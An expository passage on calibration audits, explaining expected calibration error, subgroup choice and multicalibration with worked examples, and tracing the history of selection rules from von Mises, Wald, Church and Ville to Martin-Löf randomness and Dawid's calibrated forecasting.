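# Which subgroups an auditor may check, and what a calibration audit therefore certifies

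## What a calibration audit checks and what it can certify

In a calibration audit, an auditor compares a model's predicted probabilities with what actually happened. If a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and people now apply it to hospital risk scores, loan decisions and language models' confidence in their answers.

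An auditor cannot check a probability against a single outcome, so a calibration audit has to average over groups of cases, and someone must choose the groups. A model can pass on one list of groups and fail badly on another, so a pass means little to a reader who does not know which groups the auditor used. The argument over which groups to include goes back to Richard von Mises's 1919 theory of random sequences.

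### Predictors, calibration and expected calibration error

A predictor is a function p that gives each case x a probability p(x) that its outcome y will be 1. For a weather service, x is all the data it has the evening before, and y is 1 if it rains the next day. For a language model answering exam questions, x is the question, y is 1 if the model's answer is right, and p(x) is its stated confidence. The auditor is the person or organization that checks the predictor.

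A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases that get probability v, a share v turn out to have outcome 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this as

E( y | p(x) = v ) = v, for every value v that p takes,

where E stands for the average over the population. There are many rival notions, which Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2026), in *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, sort into a map, but nearly all of them start from this one.

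Real predictors miss the mark by some amount. Take an invented model that makes 1,000 predictions and uses only three values:

| Stated probability | Cases | Outcome was 1 | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% | 2 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 410 | 82% | 8 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the cases:

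ECE = Σ over v of Pr( p(x) = v ) · | E( y | p(x) = v ) − v |

Here that comes to 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.059, or about 6 points. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a much larger error for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. The model gave more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the questions, and 65.6% of those answers were correct. Its ECE over the whole set was 0.386.

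The ECE formula can be applied directly to a sample only if the predictor gives the same predictions many times. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated predictor whose predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any finite sample the predictions all differ, so each is compared with a single outcome, a 0 or a 1, that is at least a third away. The ECE of the sample therefore stays above one third however much data the auditor collects. The standard remedy is to put nearby predictions into bins and compare averages within each bin; Mariya used 15 bins of equal width. But the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu describe a case with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always 1, to which a predictor assigns values slightly below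 and slightly above one half. The binned error is zero if the number of bins is odd and almost one half if it is even. An ECE therefore means little without the binning rule, and the auditor should settle that rule before looking at the results.

### Why one outcome settles nothing

If the model states 70% on a question, whether it then gets that question right or wrong is little evidence about whether the 70% was well founded, since answers given a well-founded 70% are wrong three times in ten. A single outcome can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0 or 1.

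Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In the first, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the second, God picked a random half of the days before time began, and the chance of rain is 100% on those days and 0% on the others. An observer could not tell which world they were in from any record of rainfall, however long.

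Data can test a model's averages over many cases. If answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, the share of right answers in a sample of 1,000 will fall within 3 points of 70% about 95% of the time. A share of 60% would be strong evidence against the model. Roth and colleagues think data bear on individual probabilities only in this way, because a model's individual probabilities imply an average for any large group, and the model is wrong if the observed average contradicts it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define calibration against the underlying probabilities, which nobody can observe, and then show that on a large enough group it also holds for observed outcomes, up to sampling error.

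### Four thousand questions

Now let a model answer 4,000 questions and state 70% confidence on every one. Half the questions are in English and half in other languages. Half are about law and half about medicine, with 1,000 questions in each combination. The number of right answers is as follows:

| | Law | Medicine | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |
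| Other languages | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |
| All languages | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) |

The model states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time overall. An auditor who splits the questions by language finds 70% accuracy both in English and in other languages, and one who splits them by subject finds 70% in both law and medicine. The ECE is therefore zero on the full set and on each of these four groups. But in each of the four combinations of language and subject, the stated confidence is off by 20 points.

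Let s be +1 for English and −1 for other languages, and let t be +1 for law and −1 for medicine. The accuracy in each cell is 0.7 + 0.2·s·t. Averaging over either attribute cancels the second term, because half the cells contribute +0.2 and half −0.2, so only an auditor who looks at both attributes together can see the errors. Chance doesn't explain them, since with 1,000 questions in a cell, a gap of 20 points is more than twelve standard errors.

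A law office abroad that accepts 1,000 of the model's answers at 70% confidence expects 300 mistakes but gets 500.

In practice, calibration errors in different subgroups can offset each other when the results are pooled. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) tested a model that picks among fixed options on about 20,000 questions from 11 sources. The expected calibration error was 0.016 with all the questions pooled, but 0.035 when computed for each source and averaged by number of questions, because the model was overconfident on tests of knowledge and underconfident on judgements of grammar. Language hardly mattered, since the gap between confidence and accuracy on matched questions in 26 European languages varied about as much as sampling noise would produce. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) did find a language effect. Confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points in English,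 and moving to Swahili added 3.5 points of overconfidence because accuracy fell more than confidence did. The two results need not conflict, as Swahili is very different from the European languages Imam tested, but nobody could have known beforehand which way of splitting the questions would matter for which model.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined public synthetic data from an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, after converting its score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no error overall, but the predictions were too low for roughly the sickest third of patients and too high for the rest.

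The table also illustrates what philosophers call the reference class problem. An English law question belongs to the English questions and to the law questions, where the model is right 70% of the time, but also to the English law questions, where it is right 90% of the time. It is unclear which figure is the probability that the answer is right. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises this problem as an objection to the hope that calibration within groups will fix the meaning of an individual's score. Without knowing the right group for a person, we cannot tell what the score means for them, even with the calibration guarantee. If we did know the right group, we could look up its frequency and would not need the guarantee. The objection seems right about individuals. It does not affect an audit that makes claims only about groups, but such an audit should never be read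 as a promise about a single case.

### Subgroups and the admissible class

A selection rule picks cases without using their own outcomes. The cases it picks form a subgroup, written as a function c with c(x) = 1 for cases in the subgroup and c(x) = 0 for all others. For example, "English" and "English and law" are both subgroups. The admissible class, C, is the set of subgroups that an audit may check.

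The auditor must choose groups without looking at the outcomes, because otherwise any predictor that is ever uncertain could be made to look miscalibrated. For example, an auditor who selected the 1,200 questions that the model got wrong would find 70% confidence and no right answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an auditor sees the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than the model predicted. The model may have underestimated them, or they may have been lucky. The researchers therefore judge the model only on groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand, and they build C from the groups that a computation of limited size can identify.

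Two conditions then say what it means to pass on a whole class with tolerance α. Multiaccuracy asks that on every subgroup the average prediction be close to the average outcome:

| E( y − p(x) | c(x) = 1 ) | ≤ α, for every c in C.

Multicalibration asks for this at each predicted value separately:

| E( y | c(x) = 1, p(x) = v ) − v | ≤ α, for every c in C and every value v.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration and multiaccuracy, along with an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor. They called the weaker condition, multiaccuracy, "accuracy in expectation", and its present name comes from *Multiaccuracy* (2018). Their full definition of multicalibration exempts a small fraction of each subgroup, because some predicted values v will occur too rarely to test.

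In the example, the model outputs only one value, so the two conditions are equivalent. If C contains the whole set and the four single-attribute groups, the left-hand side is zero for every group, and the model passes with α = 0. If C also contains the four pairs, the smallest α at which the model passes is 0.2.

The conditions can differ when predictions vary within a group. A model might assign 90% to a random half of the English questions and 50% to the other half, while being right 70% of the time on both. Its average prediction for English matches its 70% accuracy, so it is multiaccurate there, but it is off by 20 points at each value it assigns. Modenesi and colleagues measure only the average error within each group, so they treat it as a screening quantity, weaker than full calibration.

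Much of the theoretical literature folds everything into a single number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) takes the worst subgroup's weighted error:

max over c in C of Σ over v of | E( c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (v − y) ) | ≤ ε,

where 1{p(x) = v} is 1 for cases with prediction v and 0 otherwise. Here the size of the group counts. Each cell in the example holds a quarter of the questions and is wrong by 0.20, so it contributes 0.05. An ε of 0.05 sounds strict, yet it permits a 20-point error on a quarter of the population, and on a group smaller than 5% it permits any error whatever. A reader of an audit needs to know which kind of tolerance it used.

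### The five parts of a certificate

Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, describes the position of a regulator or a customer who has to check a predictor that someone else trained. What such a person can hand on at the end is a certificate, meaning the statement that the audit supports. It needs five parts:

1. the admissible class, so that readers know which groups the auditor could check;
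2. the tolerance, the size of error that the audit rules out;
3. the smallest group covered, by share of the population or number of cases;
4. the population sampled, because a result on exam questions need not carry over to customers' questions;
5. the confidence level, which should hold for all the groups jointly, as an auditor who checks a hundred groups at 95% confidence each will raise about five false alarms on a flawless model.

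The third part, the minimum subgroup size, stops the auditor from splitting the questions until each one is its own group. In a group of one question, a stated 70% misses by 30 points if the answer is right and by 70 if it is wrong, however good the model is. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) therefore includes the limit in the hypothesis it tests, which is that the model performs well enough on every subgroup above a minimum share of the population.

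Modenesi and colleagues, for example, form their groups on one part of the data and look at the outcomes in the audit sample only once, after fixing everything else. In their main setting, each group they test must have at least 100 audit cases, with at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. They set their confidence intervals to target a 5% chance of any false alarm across a whole family of tests. Where an interval is narrow enough, they report the size of error it excludes. They list groups with too little data as untested, so that readers don't assume those groups passed, and they limit their claims to the audit sample.

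For the 4,000 questions, treated as independent random draws, an auditor could write either of the following.

> *Single attributes.* For questions drawn in the same way as these 4,000, the model's accuracy is within 3 points of its stated 70%, both overall and in each of four groups: English, other languages, law and medicine. The smallest of these groups makes up half the questions. The five statements hold jointly with 95% confidence.

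> *Pairs.* On questions drawn in the same way, the model's accuracy is within 25 points of its stated 70% in each of the same five groups and in each of the four combinations of language and subject. The smallest of these groups makes up a quarter of the questions. The nine statements hold jointly with 95% confidence.

The 3 points come from sampling error. With 2,000 answers the standard error is about 1 point, and splitting a 5% risk of error among five statements requires a margin of about 2.6 standard errors. Splitting it among nine requires about 2.8, which puts accuracy in the two weak cells between 45.6% and 54.4%. The 25 points is the distance from the stated 70% to the bottom of that range, rounded up. The same intervals support the finding that the stated 70% is at least 15 points too high in those two cells and at least 17 points too low in the other two. If the questions came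 in batches, say from a handful of exams, they would not be independent and all these margins would have to be wider.

Both certificates are true of the same model and the same answers, but a seller would prefer to show the first. Even the second may average over differences, because the English law figure could combine, for instance, contracts at 100% and crime at 80%. Each finer division requires more labelled answers, so the auditor has to stop somewhere.

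### Calibration is not accuracy

The model in the example always states 70%, which is also its overall rate of right answers. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell one case from another. Gopalan and Hu list this among the chief limits of calibration. It is also why calibration is so easy to achieve when there are no groups to check. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that estimating a single average is enough.

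A second predictor assigns 90% confidence to answers on English law and other-language medicine, and 50% to answers in the other two cells. It also has an ECE of zero, but it is far more useful. A user who can have a person check only half the answers would send the 2,000 at 50% and catch 1,000 of the 1,200 mistakes. With the first predictor, the user could only pick answers at random and would catch about 600.

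Squared error picks up the difference that calibration misses. Write r(x) for the true rate of right answers in the cell to which x belongs. For predictors like these two, which depend only on the cell,

E( (y − p(x))² ) = E( (p(x) − r(x))² ) + E( (y − r(x))² ).

For the constant 70% this gives 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21. For the second predictor the first term is zero, so the total is 0.17. The 0.17 in both totals is uncertainty that remains even when the cell is known.

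Calibration can also change while accuracy, the share of right answers, stays the same. Mariya divided the model's log-scores for the answer options by a single number, called a temperature. This softens the confidence but keeps the options in the same order, so no answer changes. Qwen's accuracy on the English questions stayed at 56.1% while its ECE fell from 0.388 to 0.068. The same treatment lowered the ECE of another small model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, to 0.042 on Arabic questions, but Jais got only 30.8% of those questions right, where guessing would get 24%. Its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.579 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its ECE was low largely because its rescaled confidence was near the base rate for almost every question, like that of the base-rate forecaster.

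An auditor can expose such a forecaster by checking more groups. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% each evening. Another has a crystal ball and always correctly says 0% or 100%. Both are calibrated overall and at every value they state. The auditor then selects every second day, which requires no knowledge of the weather. It rains on all the selected days, but the first forecaster still says 50%, so only the second passes.

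## 1919–1940: which selections a random sequence must survive

Dawid's auditor exposes a forecaster by selecting every second day, using an idea from the applied mathematician and philosopher Richard von Mises (1883–1953). In 1919 von Mises proposed that a sequence of coin tosses is random only if no such selection changes the frequency of heads. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, where 1 stands for heads, fails this test, as Dawid's alternating wet and dry days do, because selecting every second term leaves only one outcome. This requirement depended on which selections were allowed, and mathematicians argued about that for the next two decades.

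### Collectives

Von Mises wanted to build probability theory on random sequences, which he called collectives, much as geometry is built on lines and planes. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) explains that he made the sequences infinite for the same reason geometers make lines infinite, to keep the theory simple.

Let y₁, y₂, … be the outcomes, each 0 or 1. A selection rule s looks at the outcomes so far and decides whether to pick the next one. Write sᵢ = 1 if the rule picks position i and sᵢ = 0 if it does not, so that sᵢ depends only on y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁. The sequence is a collective with probability p if

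(y₁ + … + yₙ) / n → p as n → ∞,

and if, for every allowed rule s that picks infinitely many positions,

(s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ) → p as n → ∞.

A rule may pick the prime-numbered positions or every toss that comes right after heads, but not the tosses that are heads. The allowed rules form the admissible class. In calibration terms, a forecaster who says p every time is calibrated on the whole sequence and on every subsequence that a rule in this class picks.

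The second condition can also be stated in terms of gambling. Suppose a gambler bets a dollar on heads at even odds and may choose which tosses to bet on. If a rule picked tosses that were 60% heads, the gambler would gain 20 cents per bet on average. In a collective with p = 1/2, the average gain per bet tends to zero under every allowed rule, so no system for choosing tosses gives a long-run average profit. According to Vitányi's *Randomness*, von Mises defended this principle as physicists defended the energy principle, by pointing to long experience, in this case that of gamblers and insurance companies.

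Calculations also depend on the condition. In one of von Mises's examples, someone cuts a collective of 0s and 1s into groups of three and replaces each group with its majority. If 1 has probability p in the collective, it has probability 3p² − 2p³ in the new sequence, which is about 74% for p = 2/3. In the sequence 110110110…, 1 also has a frequency of 2/3, but every group's majority is 1. The formula fails because every third position holds a 0, so the sequence is not a collective.

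### Why some selections have to be off limits

Von Mises was vague at first about which selection rules to allow. He could not allow them all, for a reason that *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) credits to the mathematician Kamke. For any sequence with infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, let S be the list of positions that hold a 1. The rule "pick the positions on list S" uses only position numbers, not outcomes, so the definition as worded permits it. But it picks only 1s, so the frequency of 1s in its selection is 1. The rule that picks all the other positions gives a frequency of 0. Both frequencies would have to equal p, which is impossible. If the theory allows every rule, the only collectives left are sequences whose outcomes are all the same from some point on.

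It seems that nobody can write down list S without first seeing the outcomes. Ruling out S for that reason limits the theory to rules that somebody could state beforehand, and the theory then needs a definition of those rules. The auditor who picked out the model's 1,200 wrong answers could equally well have described them by question number.

Some early proposals kept the class of allowed selection rules very small. The American mathematician Arthur Copeland in 1928, and the philosophers Hans Reichenbach in 1932 and Karl Popper in 1935, suggested conditions that in effect allow only rules based on a fixed pattern in the last few outcomes, such as "pick the toss after two heads and a tail". Sequences that pass all of these rules are easy to compute. Vitányi describes a similar case in decimal digits, Champernowne's number 0.123456789101112…, in which every block of digits turns up as often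 as it would by chance, although anyone can work out the next digit. Von Mises rejected these proposals because he did not accept that a predictable sequence could be random.

### Wald: any list of rules will do

In February 1935 Popper presented his ideas to Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna, and Abraham Wald (1902–1950), later a leading statistician, responded at once with his own proposal. Wald observed that any formal language contains only countably many formulas (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), so it can express only countably many selection rules. He proved that for any countable set of rules, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are as many collectives with probability p as there are real numbers.

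The modern proof uses an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, each with probability p of heads. A selection rule decides whether to pick each toss before it happens, so the picked tosses are also independent with probability p of heads. By the strong law of large numbers, the probability that their frequency of heads fails to tend to p is zero. A countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero, so with probability one the sequence passes every rule in a countable set. This last step does not work for the set of all rules, which is uncountable.

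Wald wanted a recipe for building the collective. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain it for a finite list of rules and p = 1/2. When the builder chooses the next outcome, the earlier outcomes already determine which rules select that position. With k rules, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. The builder alternates 1s and 0s among the positions that share a combination. Each rule therefore selects a mixture of alternating sequences, in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2.

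Here is the recipe applied to two rules. One picks the even-numbered positions, and the other picks every position right after a 1.

| Position | Rules that pick it | Outcome | Share of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | both | 1 | 2/2 |
| 3 | "after a 1" | 1 | 3/3 |
| 4 | both | 0 | 3/4 |
| 5 | neither | 0 | 3/5 |
| 6 | "even" | 1 | 4/6 |
| 7 | "after a 1" | 0 | 4/7 |
| 8 | "even" | 0 | 4/8 |

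After position 8 the pattern 11100100 repeats forever. The "even" rule picks 1, 0, 1, 0 from each block and the "after a 1" rule picks 1, 1, 0, 0, so the sequence passes both. But it is completely predictable, and a third rule, "pick every eighth position, starting with the first", would pick only 1s. Wald's recipe can also include that rule, but it then produces a different sequence, which would fail some fourth rule.

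None of this bothered Wald or von Mises. Both saw probability as an applied subject, in which any one problem involves only finitely many rules, and Wald used countable sets of rules to argue that nobody could need more. In a September 1940 address, von Mises cited Wald, along with Copeland and J. Herzberg, for the proof that his own theory was consistent.

### Church: the rules a program can carry out

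Wald's theorem holds for any countable set of rules, so it does not determine which set to use. In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed the computable rules, those that a computer program could carry out. Programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many, and Wald's theorem applies. The class contains almost any rule that a person could think of. Applying one computable rule to the output of another is also a computable rule, so a selection from a collective is again a collective.

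But no program can generate a collective in Church's sense. If one could, a selection rule could run the same program, compute each outcome in advance and select only the 1s. Wald's recipe does not provide such a program because, as Bienvenu and colleagues explain, no program can list all the computable rules and nothing else.

Church's class is very large compared with what people can check. In his 1919 paper, von Mises remarked that the fifth decimals in a table of logarithms, for the numbers up to 10,000, look roughly like a collective. A program can compute logarithms, so an infinite version of that table is not random by Church's standard. Bienvenu and Shen wonder whether von Mises had in mind a weaker notion, in which a sequence must pass only simple rules, but the remark is isolated and they leave the question open.

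### Ville's theorem

In the table above, the share of 1s never falls below one half. Jean Ville (1910–1989), a French doctoral student who was at Menger's seminar when Popper and Wald spoke, proved that no choice of rules can prevent this. In the version closest to the table, his theorem of 1939 says that for any countable set of selection rules there is a sequence with three properties:

1. the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2;
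2. it also tends to 1/2 on every infinite subsequence that one of the rules picks;
3. (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n ≥ 1/2 for every n.

With finitely many rules, Wald's recipe already gives the proof. Within each combination of rules, the outcomes alternate starting with 1, so each 0 pairs with an earlier 1, and at most one 1 is unpaired at any time. The 0s therefore never outnumber the 1s in the whole sequence. Since k rules have 2ᵏ combinations, the 1s never lead by more than 2ᵏ, which becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. The same argument applies to the subsequence each rule selects.

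Infinitely many rules are harder to handle. If the builder sorts positions by all the rules together, every position might have a new combination. Each outcome would then be the first for its combination, and the sequence would be all 1s. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein show in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* that adding the rules one at a time can also fail, even if the builder waits long enough in between for the frequencies to settle. After the third rule joins, the second rule might pick only one position, which is also the third rule's first pick. It might then pick a single position together with the fourth rule, another with the fifth, and so on. Nearly all the second rule's picks would then be the first of a new combination, and therefore 1s.

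Their solution is a quota. For each rule, the builder sorts at least 3ⁱ of its picks using only the first i rules, before letting rule i + 1 play any part in sorting them. The first i rules give at most 2ⁱ combinations, so at most 2ⁱ unpaired 1s are spread over at least 3ⁱ picks. That share is at most (2/3)ⁱ, which shrinks to zero. (Lieb and colleagues actually prove the mirror image, in which the share of 1s never rises above one half.)

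By the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin exceeds n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often, and falls short by as much infinitely often, with probability one. For a million tosses, that margin is about 1,146 heads. The share of heads therefore keeps crossing one half, whereas in Ville's sequence the share of 1s never falls below one half. Lieb and colleagues show that the lead of the 1s can be made to grow more slowly than ln n, so the sequence is much too regular as well as lopsided.

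But the defect takes a long time to show. In tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads stays at or above one half throughout the first 100 tosses about 8% of the time, and throughout the first 10,000 about 0.8% of the time. The probability reaches zero only over an infinite run.

### What a bet can catch

A selection rule tests the average gain per bet, but a gambler can get rich even if that average tends to zero. Suppose a gambler starts with a dollar and bets a dollar on 1 at every position of a Ville sequence. The 1s are never behind, so the gambler never has less than the starting dollar. If the lead of the 1s grows without limit, so does the gambler's fortune. But the lead grows more slowly than the number of bets, so the sequence still passes a frequency check.

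The lead in the table's sequence does not grow, because it returns to zero after every eighth outcome. But whenever the 1s and 0s are level, the next outcome must be a 1, or the 0s would take the lead. A gambler who stakes everything at those moments doubles the money every eight outcomes and has $1,024 after 80. "Pick the next position whenever the count is level" is a selection rule, and it would also have exposed this sequence. If the list includes that rule and similar ones for a lead of one, two, three and so on, as Church's class does, then the lead in any Ville sequence that passes them must grow without limit, and the flat one-dollar bets succeed.

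Ville's general test is a strategy that may vary its stakes but may never go into debt. Let m(w) be the gambler's money after the outcomes w. Fair odds mean that

m(w) = ( m(w followed by 0) + m(w followed by 1) ) / 2.

Ville called a function with this property a martingale. A sequence fails the test if the gambler's money grows without limit on it. For any selection rule, some martingale grows without limit on every sequence that fails the rule, so betting tests are at least as powerful as selection rules. A gambler can also divide the starting dollar among countably many strategies, and the total grows without limit if the money in any one of them does. A single martingale can therefore replace a countable set of rules.

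Ville proved that for every property with probability zero, there is a betting strategy, called a martingale, whose money grows without bound on every sequence that has the property. If a fraction ε of all sequences of length N have some property, a gambler can multiply the starting money by 1/ε on each of them. About 8% of 100-toss records are one-sided, so a gambler who bets on that pattern can turn $1 into about $12.50 when it occurs. With 10,000 tosses, the payout is about $125. Conversely, if the coin is fair, no strategy has more than a 1/C chance of ever multiplying its money by C. Some recent audit methods use this bound, called Ville's inequality.

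Ville's critique reached a wide audience at a conference in Geneva in October 1937, where his supervisor, Maurice Fréchet, used it in a broad attack on collectives. Wald protested that critics who had blamed the theory for excluding some sequences were now blaming it for not excluding enough. He also doubted that every property with probability one mattered as much as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted the theorem and saw no reason to change his theory, though he admitted he did not understand Ville's alternative. Bienvenu and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views of how probability relates to the world. Von Mises thought it did so through frequencies, while the French school thought it did so through predictions with probability close to one, including the convergence of frequencies.

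How much a Ville sequence matters to an audit depends on what the user has at stake. It does little harm if the auditor certifies only that the average error is within some tolerance, because that error approaches zero as the number of cases grows. But a bookmaker who offers even odds on every outcome of the sequence can lose an unlimited amount.

Using martingales still requires choosing a class. Any single sequence has probability zero, so some martingale's capital grows without limit on it, and no sequence survives them all. In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf limited the tests to those that an algorithm can carry out. His tests reject a set of sequences if some algorithm, given any ε > 0, can list finite beginnings that cover the set and have a total probability of at most ε. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it belongs to no such set. There are only countably many algorithms,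 so a sequence of fair coin tosses is Martin-Löf random with probability one. The definition also excludes one-sided sequences. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (Tadaki, 2016) reports that Martin-Löf considered these random sequences to be the collectives that von Mises had wanted to define. The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr then showed that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when it survives every martingale whose values an algorithm can approximate from below. He saw no good reason to allow approximation from below but not from above, so he proposed a smaller class of tests.

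### Fixing the rules beforehand

Von Mises insisted that the rules be chosen before the sequence is seen, and that they suit the problem at hand. As Derr and Williamson point out, anyone who already has a sequence can easily find rules that it passes. Someone who had seen 11100100 repeating could choose the "even" and "after a 1" rules and declare the sequence random. A critic can also cheat, by using a rule like list S to make a sequence fail.

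A strict ban on late rules also excludes some patterns that are convincing even though nobody thought of them in time. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives an example that he credits to Leonid Levin. A ruling party wins just over 99% of the vote in 30 elections in a row, and in every second election the third decimal of its share matches the corresponding digit of π. If those decimals were random, the probability of 15 matches would be one in 10¹⁵. A one-dollar bet on the pattern, at fair odds, would have paid 10¹⁵ dollars, but someone would have had to place it before the elections, and it is unlikely that anyone would have thought of π.

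Gács answers that patterns with short descriptions are rare enough for a critic to bet on all of them in advance. The critic divides one dollar among them, with larger shares for shorter descriptions. Even if the π pattern received only a millionth of the dollar, it would pay a billion dollars. So the critic only has to choose how to divide the money beforehand, without naming the pattern, though a more complicated pattern pays less. No program can compute the ideal division exactly, so people have to use approximations.

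### Sensitive groups as selection rules

Derr and Williamson apply von Mises's theory to fairness in machine learning. Suppose people are arranged in a sequence, and yᵢ is 1 if a bank's model recommends a loan for person i. A sensitive group, such as women or people over 60, picks out some positions in the sequence, just as a selection rule does. Under one common criterion, the model is fair to the group if 1s are as frequent within the group as in the whole sequence. This is von Mises's second condition, with the group as the selection rule. They therefore state as a proposition that a sequence with a limiting frequency is fair to a set of groups if and only if it is random relative to that set.

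The proof takes one line because the two definitions are the same equation. The proposition is useful because it extends the old results about collectives to groups of people. For example, the objection to unrestricted selection shows that only a practically constant sequence can be fair to every possible group. Derr and Williamson conclude that "perfectly fair" data either do not exist or are statistically useless.

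The same translation works for calibration. Let yᵢ be the actual outcomes of the cases to which a predictor gives probability v. In an infinite population, multicalibration with zero tolerance means that these outcomes are random, with probability v, relative to the admissible class. In the example of the 4,000 questions, the right and wrong answers behave like a collective relative to the four single-attribute groups, but no longer do so when English law is added to the class. If the class included every group, a predictor could pass only by giving probabilities of 0 or 1 and practically always being right.

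Derr and Williamson think that choosing the selection rules is an ethical decision, which cannot be settled by a universal definition of randomness. For example, they write that adopting Martin-Löf's definition as the universal one would fix the rules as the partial computable ones, which are rules carried out by a program that may run forever on some inputs without giving an answer. A random sequence would then be fair to every group that such a rule defines. They object that nobody knows what these groups mean ethically, or whether gender is one of them.

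The objection is a good one, but Ville's theorem shows that the description of Martin-Löf randomness is only partly correct. Every Martin-Löf random sequence passes every partial computable selection rule, but the converse is false. Because there are only countably many such rules, Ville's theorem gives a sequence that passes them all while its share of 1s never falls below one half, as Vitányi notes for exactly this class. That sequence is fair to every partial computable group but is not Martin-Löf random. The theorem gives such a counterexample for any countable set of selection rules, so no such set can be equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition. The proposition still holds, because it defines randomness relative to a set of rules.

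The extra strength of Martin-Löf's definition may have nothing to do with fairness. Suppose the bank's decisions follow a Ville sequence. Every infinite group that a program can define gets loans at a long-run rate of one half, so none of these groups has grounds to complain about its rate. A martingale can make unlimited money on the sequence only because the bank has made at least as many loans as refusals at every point.

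## 1982–2009: forecasts tested on selected days

In a collective, an outcome's probability is the same on every trial. A weather forecaster may say 30% one evening and 80% the next, so von Mises's condition does not fit forecasts as it stands. Dawid adapted it in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) by comparing the share of rainy days on a selected subsequence with the average forecast for those days. Three years later he proved that two forecasters who pass this test for every computable selection rule must converge on the same probabilities. By 2003, game theorists had shown that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass, although Dawid's result had seemed to show that frequencies on selected days could single out the right forecasts.

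### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i, and let pᵢ be the probability of rain that the forecaster gives the evening before. As before, sᵢ is 1 on the selected days and 0 on the rest. The choice may depend on anything known that evening, including earlier weather and the forecast pᵢ itself, but not on yᵢ. After k days, with n = s₁ + … + sₖ of them selected, the error on the selection is

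( s₁(y₁ − p₁) + … + sₖ(yₖ − pₖ) ) / n.

If every forecast is the same p, asking this error to tend to zero is von Mises's condition again.

Dawid's forecaster is a Bayesian who starts with a probability distribution over everything that might happen and each evening gives the probability of rain conditional on what has happened so far. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must assign probability one to the error tending to zero on any permitted selection that picks infinitely many days.

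In the proof, a gambler bets on rain on each selected day. If day i is the n-th selected day, the gambler buys a ticket that pays 1/n dollars if it rains, at the forecaster's price of pᵢ/n, and so gains (yᵢ − pᵢ)/n. The forecaster considers each bet fair, so the gambler's total winnings are a martingale under the forecaster's own distribution. The variance of yᵢ − pᵢ is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of yᵢ − pᵢ over the selected days tends to zero.

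An auditor checks ordinary calibration by selecting days with similar forecasts, such as those near 30%, and comparing the forecasts with how often it rained. Other selections can expose errors that this check misses. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent, with an unknown but constant chance of rain, and who forecasts a chance of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If it rains on half of all days in the long run, these forecasts approach 50% and are calibrated. But if it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day, an auditor who selects those days will find that forecasts of about 50% were too low.

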